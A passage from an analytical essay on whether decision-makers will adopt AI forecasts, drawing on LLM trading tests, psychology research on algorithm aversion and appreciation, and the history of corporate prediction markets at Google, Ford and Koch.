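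2(*f* − *q*)(*p* − *q*) = [(*q* − *p*)² − (*f* − *p*)²] + (*f* − *q*)²

The term in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage in accuracy over the market. The last term is the squared disagreement between forecaster and market, which is never negative. So a forecaster who is more accurate than the market always has a positive expected profit, and one who isn't can still have one if the disagreement is large enough. In the 90% example, the accuracy term is −0.08 and the disagreement term is 0.16, so the expected profit is 8 cents on 0.8 of a contract.

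Tests with real and simulated money gave mixed results, partly because they used different models and betting rules.

| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, on Kalshi | Gave six models $10,000 each to trade with for 57 days in early 2026 | Every model lost money, between 16% and 30.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, on Polymarket | Let the same six models choose from the whole market, for about a month | An average loss of 1.1% |
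| Gu and colleagues | Simulated bets on past markets, sized by the Brier rule | Returns of 38.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 29.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 26.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The same six models did much better on one exchange than on the other, so their returns depended on the trading conditions as well as on their forecasts. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) treats turning a belief into a trade as a separate skill, and describes a system in which fixed rules, not the language model, choose the markets and bet sizes. Even recent models can lose money without a suitable rule. In *ForecastGym* (November 2026), four of them, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, lost 3.7 to 5.7 cents per dollar staked when they held their bets to the end, though the margins of error included a profit.

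The simulation by Gu and colleagues shows that accurate models can make money, but it assumed that the bets would not move prices, and one of the researchers works for Kalshi's research arm. Choosing a forecaster by its profits can also mislead, because one version of GPT-5.5 returned 16.8% despite being less accurate than the market. A leader shown a trading profit would need to know how the system made it, over how many bets, and whether it had made the same forecasts in public.

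### Forecasts inside everyday assistants

AI forecasts could reach leaders without anyone deciding to adopt them. In his essay for Asterisk, Schwarz notes that many companies and policymakers already get information from chatbots, whose advice contains implicit forecasts. An official who asks whether new tariffs will survive in court is asking for a forecast, whether or not the answer includes a probability, and so is a manager who asks about the biggest risks in a business plan. When the Swedish prime minister asks ChatGPT for a second opinion on a policy, the answer probably depends on a prediction of the policy's effects.

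These implicit forecasts may become more accurate without users doing anything. Alexander sees no reason why ChatGPT and Claude should not offer what the specialised companies do. In July he put ordinary models 9 to 12 months behind the specialised systems, and by November he put the gap at about six months. He expected them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. Schwarz told Collier, in *Behind the scenes*, that within five years people would get forecasts from their everyday AI systems whatever happened to prediction markets.

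This is a plausible route to wide use, but it gives little support to the idea that a proven record wins adoption. Schwarz bets that his readers would prefer Claude's answer to a Polymarket price even if Claude's were less accurate, because a chatbot can explain the background and help them decide what to do. If he is right, people will adopt AI forecasts for convenience, and the forecasts' accuracy will depend on what AI companies choose to improve. Advice with no stated probability also can't be scored, so a minister could rely on it for years without learning how accurate it was.

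Schwarz thinks most decisions rest on norms and social consensus, so probabilities that newspapers print and colleagues discuss could sway a government more than one official's private conversation with a chatbot.

### Whether accuracy is enough or only helps

The strong version of the optimistic claim is that leaders will use forecasts once a good record is public, even if nothing else about their institutions changes. The weak version is that accuracy is necessary and makes adoption more likely, but that cost, incentives and habits also matter. Even the weak version needs qualifying. Forecasts must be accurate to be worth using, but people readily use forecasts that have no record behind them, as the executives who consulted ChatGPT about Nvidia did.

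Schwarz once held something close to the strong version, predicting that highly visible prediction markets with plenty of money in them would lead people in government to make better decisions. Such markets now exist, and in *AI Superforecasters Are Here* he calls his prediction "totally falsified". The failure is not quite conclusive, because about 90% of Kalshi's trading volume is sports betting and the markets had been prominent for only about a year. Metaculus is a better test. Schwarz, its former chief technology officer, says it has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts on global risks, health and technology over more than ten years, with minimal effect on institutions. He concludes that the hard part is getting forecasts to the people who could use them. But Metaculus could not take whatever question a minister chose and answer it within five minutes, so its record doesn't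 settle whether that speed and choice will lead institutions to use AI forecasts.

Alexander expects finance to change first, then what he calls savvy institutions, and he hopes that parts of government will follow. He is pessimistic about politicians and voters. He argues that governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, and he doubts they would stop just because one more expert, this time an AI, objected. People with excellent chatbots on their phones still repeat claims they could disprove with a quick check. He is more hopeful about what a track record could do over time. If AI systems make some very good calls over the next decade, relying on their judgment may gradually come to seem normal, much as some bad calls by experts in recent years taught people to distrust expertise.

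In November, Alexander wrote that politicians are hard to convince but rationalists and effective altruists are easy. Members of these overlapping movements are used to reasoning with explicit probabilities, and many work on AI safety. He thinks that if AI systems could forecast AI progress well, their forecasts could quickly start to guide AI policy and grants.

Good forecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress. Alexander says top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, before the year ended, and AI later solved one. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the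 most, while AI experts did better. People in AI safety who judge forecasters by their records therefore have reason to trust them on elections but be wary of them on AI.

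## The case that people reject algorithms because of how they react to errors

Psychologists have found that people often trust an algorithm less after watching it make forecasts, even when it has just beaten them. Showing leaders a system's track record can therefore make them less confident in it. This reaction is a form of algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human's forecast to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. Other experiments have found algorithm appreciation, in which people give the same advice more weight if they think it came from an algorithm. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the people who favoured the algorithm had usually not yet seen it make a mistake.

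### Betting on a model or on oneself

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence for aversion, from five experiments with real data and real money. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school. They read details of past applicants, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted the percentile at which each had ranked for success among classmates. The measure of success combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the student's first employer, and promotions and pay rises over the next two years. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

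The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the right answers. A third group made its own predictions and saw the model's alongside them, and the last group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. They had to make the same choice for all ten.

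Two of the later experiments, run online, asked people to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers, a task on which the model made about half as much error as the participants. In the last experiment, participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first experiment. The final column of the table, calculated from the published test statistics, compares people who had seen both forecasters with people who had not seen the model. A value of 0 means that seeing the model made no difference to their choice, and a value of 1 would mean that everyone who had seen it rejected it and everyone else chose it.

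| Experiment | Task | Participants | Average pay from the model | Average pay from the human | Effect of seeing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Business students | 361 | $1.78 | $1.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | Business students | 206 | $1.77 | $1.09 | Everyone saw both |
| 3a | Airline passengers | 410 | $0.48 | $0.31 | 0.12 |
| 3b | Airline passengers | 1,036 | $0.49 | $0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | Business students, against a stranger | 354 | $1.79 | $1.38 | 0.23 |

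Betting on the model would have earned people more in every experiment, but those who had watched it forecast were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Across the five experiments, 741 people watched both the model and a human forecast, and 83% of them saw the model do better. They were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the human's errors, which were larger, did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

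Participants also lost more confidence in the model than in themselves. In the first experiment, people with no practice rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while people who had watched it make forecasts rated theirs at 2.49. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after practice, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to drivers who forgive themselves for choosing a slow route but stop trusting a GPS that makes the same mistake.

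The model's errors disappointed people partly because they had expected too much of it. Participants with no practice at the airline task thought the model would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They also expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people actually got about 2. Those who had watched the model lowered their estimate of its score to about 15, which was still far too high.

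### What a public record puts on display

These results cast doubt on the optimistic view because a track record includes errors as well as successes. Suppose an AI system correctly gives each of ten unrelated events an 80% chance of happening. There is still about an 89% chance that at least one of them won't happen, which would look like a failure to a minister following the forecasts. If each apparent failure reduces the minister's trust in the system more than it would reduce their trust in an adviser, a longer record could leave the minister less willing to use the system.

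Alexander's hope that AI could build a reputation like Nate Silver's faces the same problem. Silver's election model called all 50 states correctly in 2012, and journalists celebrated it as a triumph of statistical prediction. Dietvorst and colleagues doubt that people would be as enthusiastic about algorithms that make visible mistakes, as nearly all forecasting systems do.

Most of their participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. If leaders behave the same way, they may not switch to AI just because it matches the best human forecasters.

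However, the effect was much weaker in the airline experiments, where the model's lead was largest. In the smaller of the two, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model do better. A large enough advantage might therefore overcome the aversion, though the airline experiments also differed in their participants, their pay and the number of forecasts at stake. Aversion was also far from universal. Among people in the larger airline experiment who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it forecast still bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

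Participants in these experiments also saw results one at a time and had to work out for themselves who was ahead. A leaderboard gives the comparison directly, so a decision-maker can read that a system beat 90% of professional forecasters over 300 questions without watching each miss. Presenting the same record this way may be more persuasive, but these experiments did not test it.

### When people prefer the algorithm

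People often favour an algorithm they have not seen fail. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) measured reliance on a scale from 0% for ignoring the advice to 100% for adopting it completely.

The advice was always the average of many earlier participants' answers. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully describe the same number either as other people's estimate or as the output of an algorithm. Any difference in how much participants relied on the advice therefore came from the label.

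| What people estimated | Participants | Movement towards "algorithm" | Movement towards "other people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| A song's place in next week's chart | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| How much someone would like a potential date | 286 | 38% | 26% |

People gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human advice, even about romance. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list on judgment and decision making, to predict the dating result, the researchers expected people to lean towards the human advice.

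A further experiment helps explain why earlier results had looked so different. It used the airline task from *Algorithm Aversion*, but nobody saw any forecasts before choosing. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% of people staked their bonus on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. People were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but they trusted their own estimates more than a stranger's. Some of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore overconfidence in one's own judgment, which would lead people to discount a human adviser too.

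People who valued an algorithm's advice still relied on it far less than they should have. In another test, Logg and colleagues told people that the algorithm combined the estimates of 314 participants. One person's guess adds almost nothing to an average of 314, so people would have done best to adopt the algorithm's answer outright. They moved their own estimates only about a third of the way towards it.

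### The national security professionals

Most of these participants were students or online workers, but one experiment included people much closer to the decisions that AI forecasts might inform. Logg and colleagues put the same four questions to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. Participants estimated the weight of the person in the photograph and the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017.

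Members of the public again gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from human forecasters, while the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's, which the researchers attribute to the professionals' reluctance to take advice. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice came from human forecasters.

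This is some of the best laboratory evidence about the kind of people who advise governments, but it does not show that they distrust machines in particular, because the participants also discounted people. They might have given a superforecaster with a good record no more weight than an AI system.

The professionals' reluctance to use the advice is better established than their loss of accuracy, which rests on only three forecasts. On the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, the advice itself scored 0.04 for Tesla, 0.77 for the cyber sanctions and 0.21 for Britain's departure. The average, 0.34, is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The advice put the chance of sanctions at 12%, and they came on 29 December 2016, two days before the deadline. A fair test of whether professionals lose accuracy by ignoring good advice would need many more questions.

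### Why people give up accuracy for a chance of being right

People's reaction to algorithms' errors may stem from how they perceive error in general, not just from impatience with machines. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, proposed that people have diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error, meaning that each extra unit of error bothers them less than the one before. As Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* explains, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than that between forecasts off by 10 and 12. Someone who feels this way will risk large errors for a better chance of a perfect answer.

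A hypothetical sales manager shows how this can favour the less accurate forecaster. An algorithm's forecasts of monthly sales are always wrong by 4,000 units. A colleague is exactly right half the time and wrong by 10,000 units the other half, an average error of 5,000. The algorithm is more accurate on average. But suppose the manager's displeasure grows with the square root of the error in thousands:

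- algorithm: √4 = 2
- colleague: ½ × √0 + ½ × √10 ≈ 1.58

The manager expects less displeasure from the colleague's errors, so she prefers him. The square root is only one possible curve. If displeasure equals the error raised to some power *a*, she prefers the colleague whenever *a* is below about 0.76. If displeasure is proportional to the error (*a* = 1), she prefers the algorithm.

Dietvorst and Bharti ran nine studies with 4,820 participants. In some of them, people chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As the researchers made the outcomes more random, perfect answers became rarer for both, and people chose their own predictions more often. According to Chicago Booth, they did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was more accurate on average, because they thought their own predictions had a better chance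 of being perfect.

The newest evidence is *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025), which reports 16 studies. In one, 502 people saw two models each make nine practice predictions, then chose one model to determine their bonus. The first model was exactly right six times and wrong by 3, 7 and 11 on the other three. The second was never exactly right, but its largest error was 7. The bonus started at $1.21 and fell by one cent for each unit of squared error, so large errors were expensive. On the practice cases, the first model would have earned an average of about $1.01 and the second about $1.07, but 87% of participants chose the first.

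Calling that choice simply irrational would be unfair, because whether people chose the less accurate model depends on how errors are counted. Without squaring, the first model's average error was 2.3 and the second's was 3.2. Statisticians often square errors, as the Brier score does, to discourage large misses, but many people seem to have a different priority.

Another of the studies is closer to a leader's choice, because people could use their own predictions instead of a model's. Their own predictions missed by 1.77 on average. Half of the people could use a model that always missed by 1, and 36% of them did. The others could use a model that was exactly right half the time and off by 2 the rest, and 51% of them did. Both models had the same average error and the same expected bonus, and nearly everyone would have done better with either model than on their own.

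However, a forecaster can apparently keep people's trust without being exactly right if its errors are small and the alternative misses badly. In a third study, Dietvorst offered a choice between a model that was always off by 1 and one that was perfect twice in ten attempts but otherwise off by 4 or 8. 92% of people chose the model that was always off by 1.

The studies behind this theory mostly used single-number forecasts, such as sales or ranks. If the theory also applies to probabilities, which is an extrapolation, AI forecasts have a particular disadvantage. A system that says an event is 80% likely is never exactly right, because the event either happens or doesn't. If the 80% is well calibrated, a pundit who says the event will happen is exactly right four times in five, although the pundit's expected Brier score is worse. Listeners who mainly want a forecaster to be exactly right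 will tend to prefer the pundit. A longer record won't change that, because a well-calibrated system will still give probabilities such as 80%.

Dietvorst and Bharti, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, say that winning people over in uncertain fields is "not a case of waiting until technology improves". Wars, coups and recessions are uncertain, so even an ideal forecaster would sometimes get them wrong, and some people would reject it for those errors.

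Leaders may also judge AI against the wrong standard. In related work by Dietvorst, described by Chicago Booth, participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. They should have compared the algorithm with the human forecasts instead of with their goal. A minister who wants certainty about a ceasefire might similarly dismiss a 65% forecast as useless and then rely on her own hunch, which is no more certain.

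### How widespread the aversion is

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, suggest that people's preference for humans is small on average and varies a lot with the situation. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined two decades of experiments on consumers' responses to AI and found an average effect of −0.21, measured as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person responding to a human would be more favourable than a random person responding to AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. They argue that resistance to AI is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

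*From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis covering more people, examined what makes them accept AI. It treats AI as both a tool and a partly autonomous agent, and identifies AI's capability as one of the characteristics that affect acceptance. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined experiments that tried to reduce people's aversion to algorithms.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Main result |
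|---|---|---|
| Zehnle and colleagues | 440 effect sizes, 76,142 people | Slight aversion on average (−0.21), varying with the context |
| *From Tools to Agents* | 287 effect sizes, over 119,000 people | Acceptance depends on AI's characteristics, including its capability |
| Capogrosso and colleagues | 89 effect sizes, 32 experiments | Remedies reduce aversion by 0.23 on average |

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review in Psychological Bulletin, offers an explanation for the mixed results. Jackson Lu, a co-author, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than a human and that the decision does not need to be personalised. If either condition fails, they favour the human. For example, people readily turn to AI for stock forecasts but often want a doctor for medical diagnosis, even if the AI is more accurate (MIT Sloan, 2025).

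A track record can help only with the first of these conditions. A chief executive might accept that an AI system generally forecasts better than her analysts and still think her company is a special case that only an insider can judge. She would see her question as more like a diagnosis than a stock forecast. Under the same rule, AI forecasts will probably meet less resistance on impersonal questions, such as next year's oil price, than on whether her own merger will succeed.

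### What reduces the aversion

The best-supported remedy is to let people change the forecast a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentile scores on a maths test. They told everyone that a statistical model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. Others could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students. People were considerably more likely to use the model if they could modify its forecasts, and they earned more as a result.

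In a second experiment, people wanted some control over the forecast, but a little satisfied them nearly as well as a lot. In a third, those who could adjust the forecasts were happier with the process, more likely to believe the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose a model again later. Tight limits on adjustment also led to better forecasts in the long run, since people's changes often make an algorithm's forecasts worse.

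At the shipping company, the remedy might let the director move the AI system's 15% forecast by up to 4 points. She could lower it to 11%, still above her 10% threshold for rerouting, and she might feel that the forecast was partly hers. But nobody can enforce such limits on a prime minister, as the experimenters could on their participants, so the remedy suits an organisation that sets rules for its managers better than the person at the top. It may not be specific to machines either, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

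Repeated feedback is the remedy closest to the optimistic argument, but the evidence for it is discouraging. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* had 10 or 15 rounds of feedback, and it put them off using the model. The feedback also made their expectations more realistic, so a longer run might teach people that all forecasters err and that the model errs less. A 20-minute experiment cannot show whether that happens over several years of use. Announcing the error rate in advance is not a complete remedy either, since everyone in the maths experiment knew the model's average error and many still wanted to be able to change its forecasts.

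Showing people that a system learns might reduce their distrust, because they think of learning as a human strength. Participants in a study by Dietvorst and colleagues rated the human forecaster better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and the model better at weighing information consistently. A statistical formula doesn't improve unless someone rebuilds it, but AI forecasters have improved quickly. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people might give a machine-learning system better odds of a near-perfect forecast than a fixed formula with an identical record, though he had not tested this.

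Explanations persuade some people. In the surveys behind *In Praise of Computation*, people were about equally divided between preferring a human and preferring an algorithm across a range of settings. Learning something about the algorithm moved a significant number towards it, though a significant number didn't change their minds. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that explaining how a system works could also backfire if it makes clear that the system will make mistakes. An AI forecaster can explain each forecast in ordinary language, which a statistical model from 2015 could not. Such explanations could raise trust without making it more justified, as may have happened with the executives who consulted ChatGPT about Nvidia.

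Peer endorsement is promising but needs more testing. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend that researchers study the effect of telling people how many others found an algorithm useful. They also suggest presenting the task in more objective terms. If peer approval works, each finance ministry that uses AI forecasts could make the next one more willing to use them. Accuracy might help win the first few users, but popularity could matter more than the track record after that.

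The remedies help modestly, with an average effect of 0.23 in the meta-analysis. This means that about 56% of the time, a random person who received a remedy would be more favourable to the algorithm than a random person who did not. Remedies that changed the setting in which people used the algorithm did best, with an effect of 0.55, which raises that figure to about 65%. The average effect of the remedies can't be compared directly with the average aversion of −0.21, because the two figures come from different sets of experiments and measure different outcomes.

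### From students to senior leaders

The participants who rejected the business school model were 21 to 24 years old on average and had a few dollars at stake. Even the military research tends to use people starting their careers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested cadets at the US Military Academy for both algorithm aversion and its opposite, automation bias. These future officers have not yet spent decades forming judgments or defending them in public.

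Overconfidence in one's own judgment probably carries over to senior leaders. It appears among students, online workers and security professionals, and the security professionals took the least advice. People who have reached the top of an organisation have at least as much reason to believe in their own judgment. Dietvorst's finding that people want a forecaster to be right, and care less about how far off it is when it misses, may carry over too, since voters and boards often judge leaders the same way.

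The finding that people sharply lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it err is harder to apply to leaders, because they see errors differently. A participant saw 15 predictions in a few minutes, each followed by the right answer. A minister might see one forecast a month and learn the outcome a year later, by which time she may have moved to another department. If she never checks the outcomes, neither errors nor successes will change her view of the forecasts. She is most likely to hear about a single spectacular miss, from a newspaper or an opponent who leaves out the forecasts that turned out well. An organisation that wants leaders to judge its AI system fairly would have to collect the results itself and show them beside its human experts' results on the same questions.

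Most participants in *Algorithm Aversion* also had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none, a choice that leaders rarely face. A leader can combine an AI forecast with other advice, as people did in the appreciation experiments. Someone who would never let a machine make a decision may still move their own estimate a third of the way towards the machine's.

The people who brief a leader may be more averse to algorithms than the leader is. Participants were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm would replace, though they are cautious because the comparison runs across two experiments. In a ministry or a company, those people are the analysts, who often decide whether an AI forecast reaches the leader.

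## The case that accurate forecasts threaten the people in charge

Some leaders may believe a forecast and still not want it, because it could damage their reputation, project or career. If so, a better track record could make AI forecasts less welcome, because leaders would find it harder to ignore a forecast that everyone believes.

The economist Robin Hanson, a pioneer of prediction markets, made this case in 2011 in *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?*, published in Cato Unbound. He had been trying to sell companies internal markets in which employees bet on outcomes such as sales and project completion dates. The companies usually accepted his claim that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but usually turned him down anyway.

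Hanson argues that leaders resist accurate forecasts because forecasts have uses besides predicting the future. A leader who sounds confident about what is coming inspires people to join and work hard, and a published accuracy score could undermine that impression. Large projects depend on coalitions of supporters, who don't want a late change in the forecast to break up the coalition. Staff may also work hardest when they think a deadline is achievable but not certain. They might give up if an accurate forecast put the chance of meeting it at 5%, or relax if it put the chance at 95%. When a project fails, people look for someone to blame, so its manager doesn't want a record showing that respected colleagues had doubts.

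Hanson's account is an anecdote from someone with a product to sell. A manager who tells a salesman that his product surely works may just be ending the conversation politely. But algorithm aversion can't easily explain what Hanson saw, because the forecasts these companies turned down would have come from their own employees.

### Ego, politics and blame

Hanson's argument combines several motives, which would respond to different remedies.

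A scored record threatens a leader's ego because it shows how good her judgment is. In a discussion published by Edge, Philip Tetlock asks why eminent commentators would enter a forecasting tournament when the best they can hope for is to keep the status they already have. Fewer than 10% of the people his co-author Dan Gardner surveyed were willing to take part, even anonymously. Anonymity would have protected their reputations, so fear of public embarrassment can't be the whole explanation. They may have been too busy, or may not have wanted to know their scores.

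Tetlock thinks that people in high-stakes policy debates care less about accuracy than about defending their past positions, claiming credit and showing loyalty to their side. His extreme example is Dick Morris, a television pundit who predicted a surge for the US presidential candidate Mitt Romney. Morris later said he had known the campaign was failing and had wanted to encourage his own side. Most people are less calculating, and Tetlock doubts that they could say how much each motive affects their forecasts. As a rough test, he suggests that if your probabilities change when you enter a forecasting tournament, you were not aiming purely for accuracy before. Commentators can put other goals ahead of accuracy more easily than chief executives, who have to live with the results of their decisions.

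Forecasts become political when they could kill a project or upset a deal between colleagues. In a trial at Siemens in the 1990s, an internal market predicted that a software project would definitely be late, although the company's planning tools suggested it could be on time. A forecast like that gives the project's rivals a reason to take its budget. Hanson's example is a hiring committee whose chair wants a candidate who is decent for the company and even better for the chair's faction. An accurate forecast of who would do the job best would make it harder for the chair to get that candidate hired.

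People at different levels of a company may differ in how much they want an accurate forecast. In *The Emergence of Prediction Markets Within Business Firms*, Rhode describes a market that senior people at Microsoft set up for a team of programmers, on whether the team would meet its project manager's deadline. Rhode could readily see why the senior people wanted the information, but the project manager had much less to gain from it.

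Fear of blame can extend up the whole hierarchy. In his blog post *Fail Faster*, Hanson argues that a manager whose project has failed wants to call it bad luck that nobody could have foreseen. The manager's bosses often accept this story because they could be blamed too. He makes the same point in *Heads In The Sand*, where he calls people "two-faced" about better forecasts.

### When ignoring the machine is the safer choice

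A simple calculation shows how blame could lead a sensible person to ignore a forecaster she knows to be better than she is. Suppose a leader has to make 100 yes-or-no decisions. She would get 30 wrong on her own and 20 wrong if she followed an AI system. An ordinary mistake costs her one unit of blame, and a mistake made by following the machine costs *m* units:

- deciding alone: 30 × 1 = 30
- following the AI: 20 × *m*

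If *m* is greater than 1.5, following the AI brings her more blame in total, even though it prevents ten mistakes. Ignoring the AI is then safer for her career, though worse for her organisation.

The threshold for *m* is her own error rate divided by the AI's. If the AI made only 10 mistakes, *m* would have to exceed 3 before she was better off ignoring it, so greater accuracy helps. But if a leader's human forecasters are already as accurate as the AI, the threshold is 1, and any extra blame for trusting a machine makes her better off ignoring the AI. The best AI systems and the best human forecasters were about equally accurate in 2026, so leaders with the best human advice had the weakest career reason to switch.

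There is little evidence on how large *m* is for senior leaders. Tse and Karimov write in LSE Business Review that, at companies considering buying AI systems, they have often seen assessment teams agree about a product while few members were willing to vouch for it personally. The company gets most of the benefit if the purchase works, and the person who recommended it takes the blame if it doesn't. These are impressions from client work, and they concern buying software, not acting on forecasts.

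The value of *m* could also be less than 1. Companies sometimes hire consultants to save face, and a leader could likewise use an AI system so she can tell her board that she followed the best available model. If this halved the blame for each mistake, a leader who would make 30 mistakes in 100 decisions on her own would be safer following any system that made fewer than 60. Fear of blame can therefore lead people to rely on AI too much as well as too little.

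The balance of blame may also change once people know that an AI system has a good record. A leader who ignores its forecast and turns out to be wrong may look negligent. Suppose she gets 2 units of blame for such a mistake and 1.8 for a mistake made by following the AI.

| What the leader does | Mistakes | Blame per mistake | Total blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks for the AI forecast | 30 | 1 | 30 |
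| Asks and follows it | 20 | 1.8 | 36 |
| Asks and ignores it | 30 | 2 | 60 |

A decision-maker who has a forecast is safest following it, but she is safer still if she never asks for one. An organisation that punishes people for ignoring forecasts could therefore end up with fewer forecasts, unless it also punishes them for failing to get one. If the penalty for each mistake made without asking were also 2 units, the total penalty for never asking would rise to 60, and following the AI would become the safest option.

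Hanson hopes prediction markets will become as normal as cost accounting. If no other company kept proper accounts, a manager who proposed them would seem to be accusing colleagues of theft. Now that every company keeps them, proposing to stop would make a manager look like a thief. Forecasts could become just as hard to refuse, but only after many organisations had adopted them. Managers at the first organisations to do so would have little protection from seeming to accuse their colleagues.

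He does not expect records alone to bring this about. He writes that people in some cultures kept arriving late long after they had reliable clocks, because nobody thought less of them for it. By the same reasoning, a public leaderboard of forecasters will change little until people lose respect for those who ignore it. To encourage that change, he wanted governments to legalise betting on disputed questions and the public to treat refusing a fair bet as shameful.

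### Prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch

The best evidence on Hanson's claim comes from companies that tried internal prediction markets. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) analysed three of the largest markets, including Google's, which Cowgill had helped to create.

| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 – September 2007 | May – December 2010 | March 2008 – January 2013 |
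| Who could take part | All employees | Employees with relevant expertise | A hand-picked group |
| Number of traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Number of questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, such as launch dates and user numbers | Weekly car sales and the appeal of new features | The economy, commodity prices and politics |
| Rewards | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Lottery for $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |
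| Reduction in mean squared error compared with experts | 27% | 26% | 8–9% |

Mean squared error is like a Brier score for quantities such as car sales. Squaring the errors makes improvements look large, so a 26% reduction at Ford means the typical miss was about 14% smaller.

Ford's prediction market was compared with the strongest forecasters, since the company employed specialists to forecast sales and used their figures to plan production. The market was more accurate than the specialists, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104), partly because there were only 78 forecasts to compare. The results at Google and Koch are statistically much stronger, but the experts there were only helping to set up the bets and may not have tried as hard.

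Employees' trades also showed wishful thinking. At Google, traders were too optimistic about whether projects would finish on time. People working on a project, and their friends, were especially likely to bet on its success. They made only about 10% of the trades, and other well-informed employees bet against them. Traders' mood mattered too. When Google's share price rose 2%, prices for outcomes that were good for the company were 3 to 4 percentage points higher. Ford's traders overrated features that had lukewarm support among employees. Most of these biases shrank as traders gained experience, and in the version of their paper published in 2015, Cowgill and Zitzewitz single out only the optimism at Google as a notable bias.

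Some managers took uncomfortable forecasts well. Google had failed for six straight quarters to hire a senior executive for an important new team, and employees bet heavily that it would fail again. One Google executive told a company-wide meeting, to laughter, that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management changed its plans for the team and the type of candidate it wanted, and hired someone that quarter. Ford said it had dropped plans for a built-in vacuum cleaner and a branded bike carrier because of trading in its prediction market.

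Others reacted as Hanson would predict. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management closed or restricted a prediction market after it forecast problems with a project. One of the projects, which Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not name, became such a well-known debacle that most readers would have heard of it.

These four cases are the most direct evidence that accurate forecasts can threaten leaders, but the companies may have had acceptable reasons for closing their markets. Management may already have known about the problems and wanted to avoid demoralising staff. A market that reveals a looming failure can also create inside information, which obliges a company to restrict employees' share trading or tell its investors. For this reason, Google avoided running markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. We also don't know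 how many other companies' markets forecast trouble and stayed open, so the four cases don't show how common such closures are.

### Why most corporate markets closed

Most corporate prediction markets ended without a confrontation. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland reviewed their history in 2021 for Upstart, an AI lending company considering forecasting methods. Boeing, General Electric, Microsoft, Nokia and many other large companies had tried such markets, usually briefly. Google's first market closed after its main advocates left and, according to *Mantic Monday*, nobody really knew what to do with it. Employees started another in 2020.

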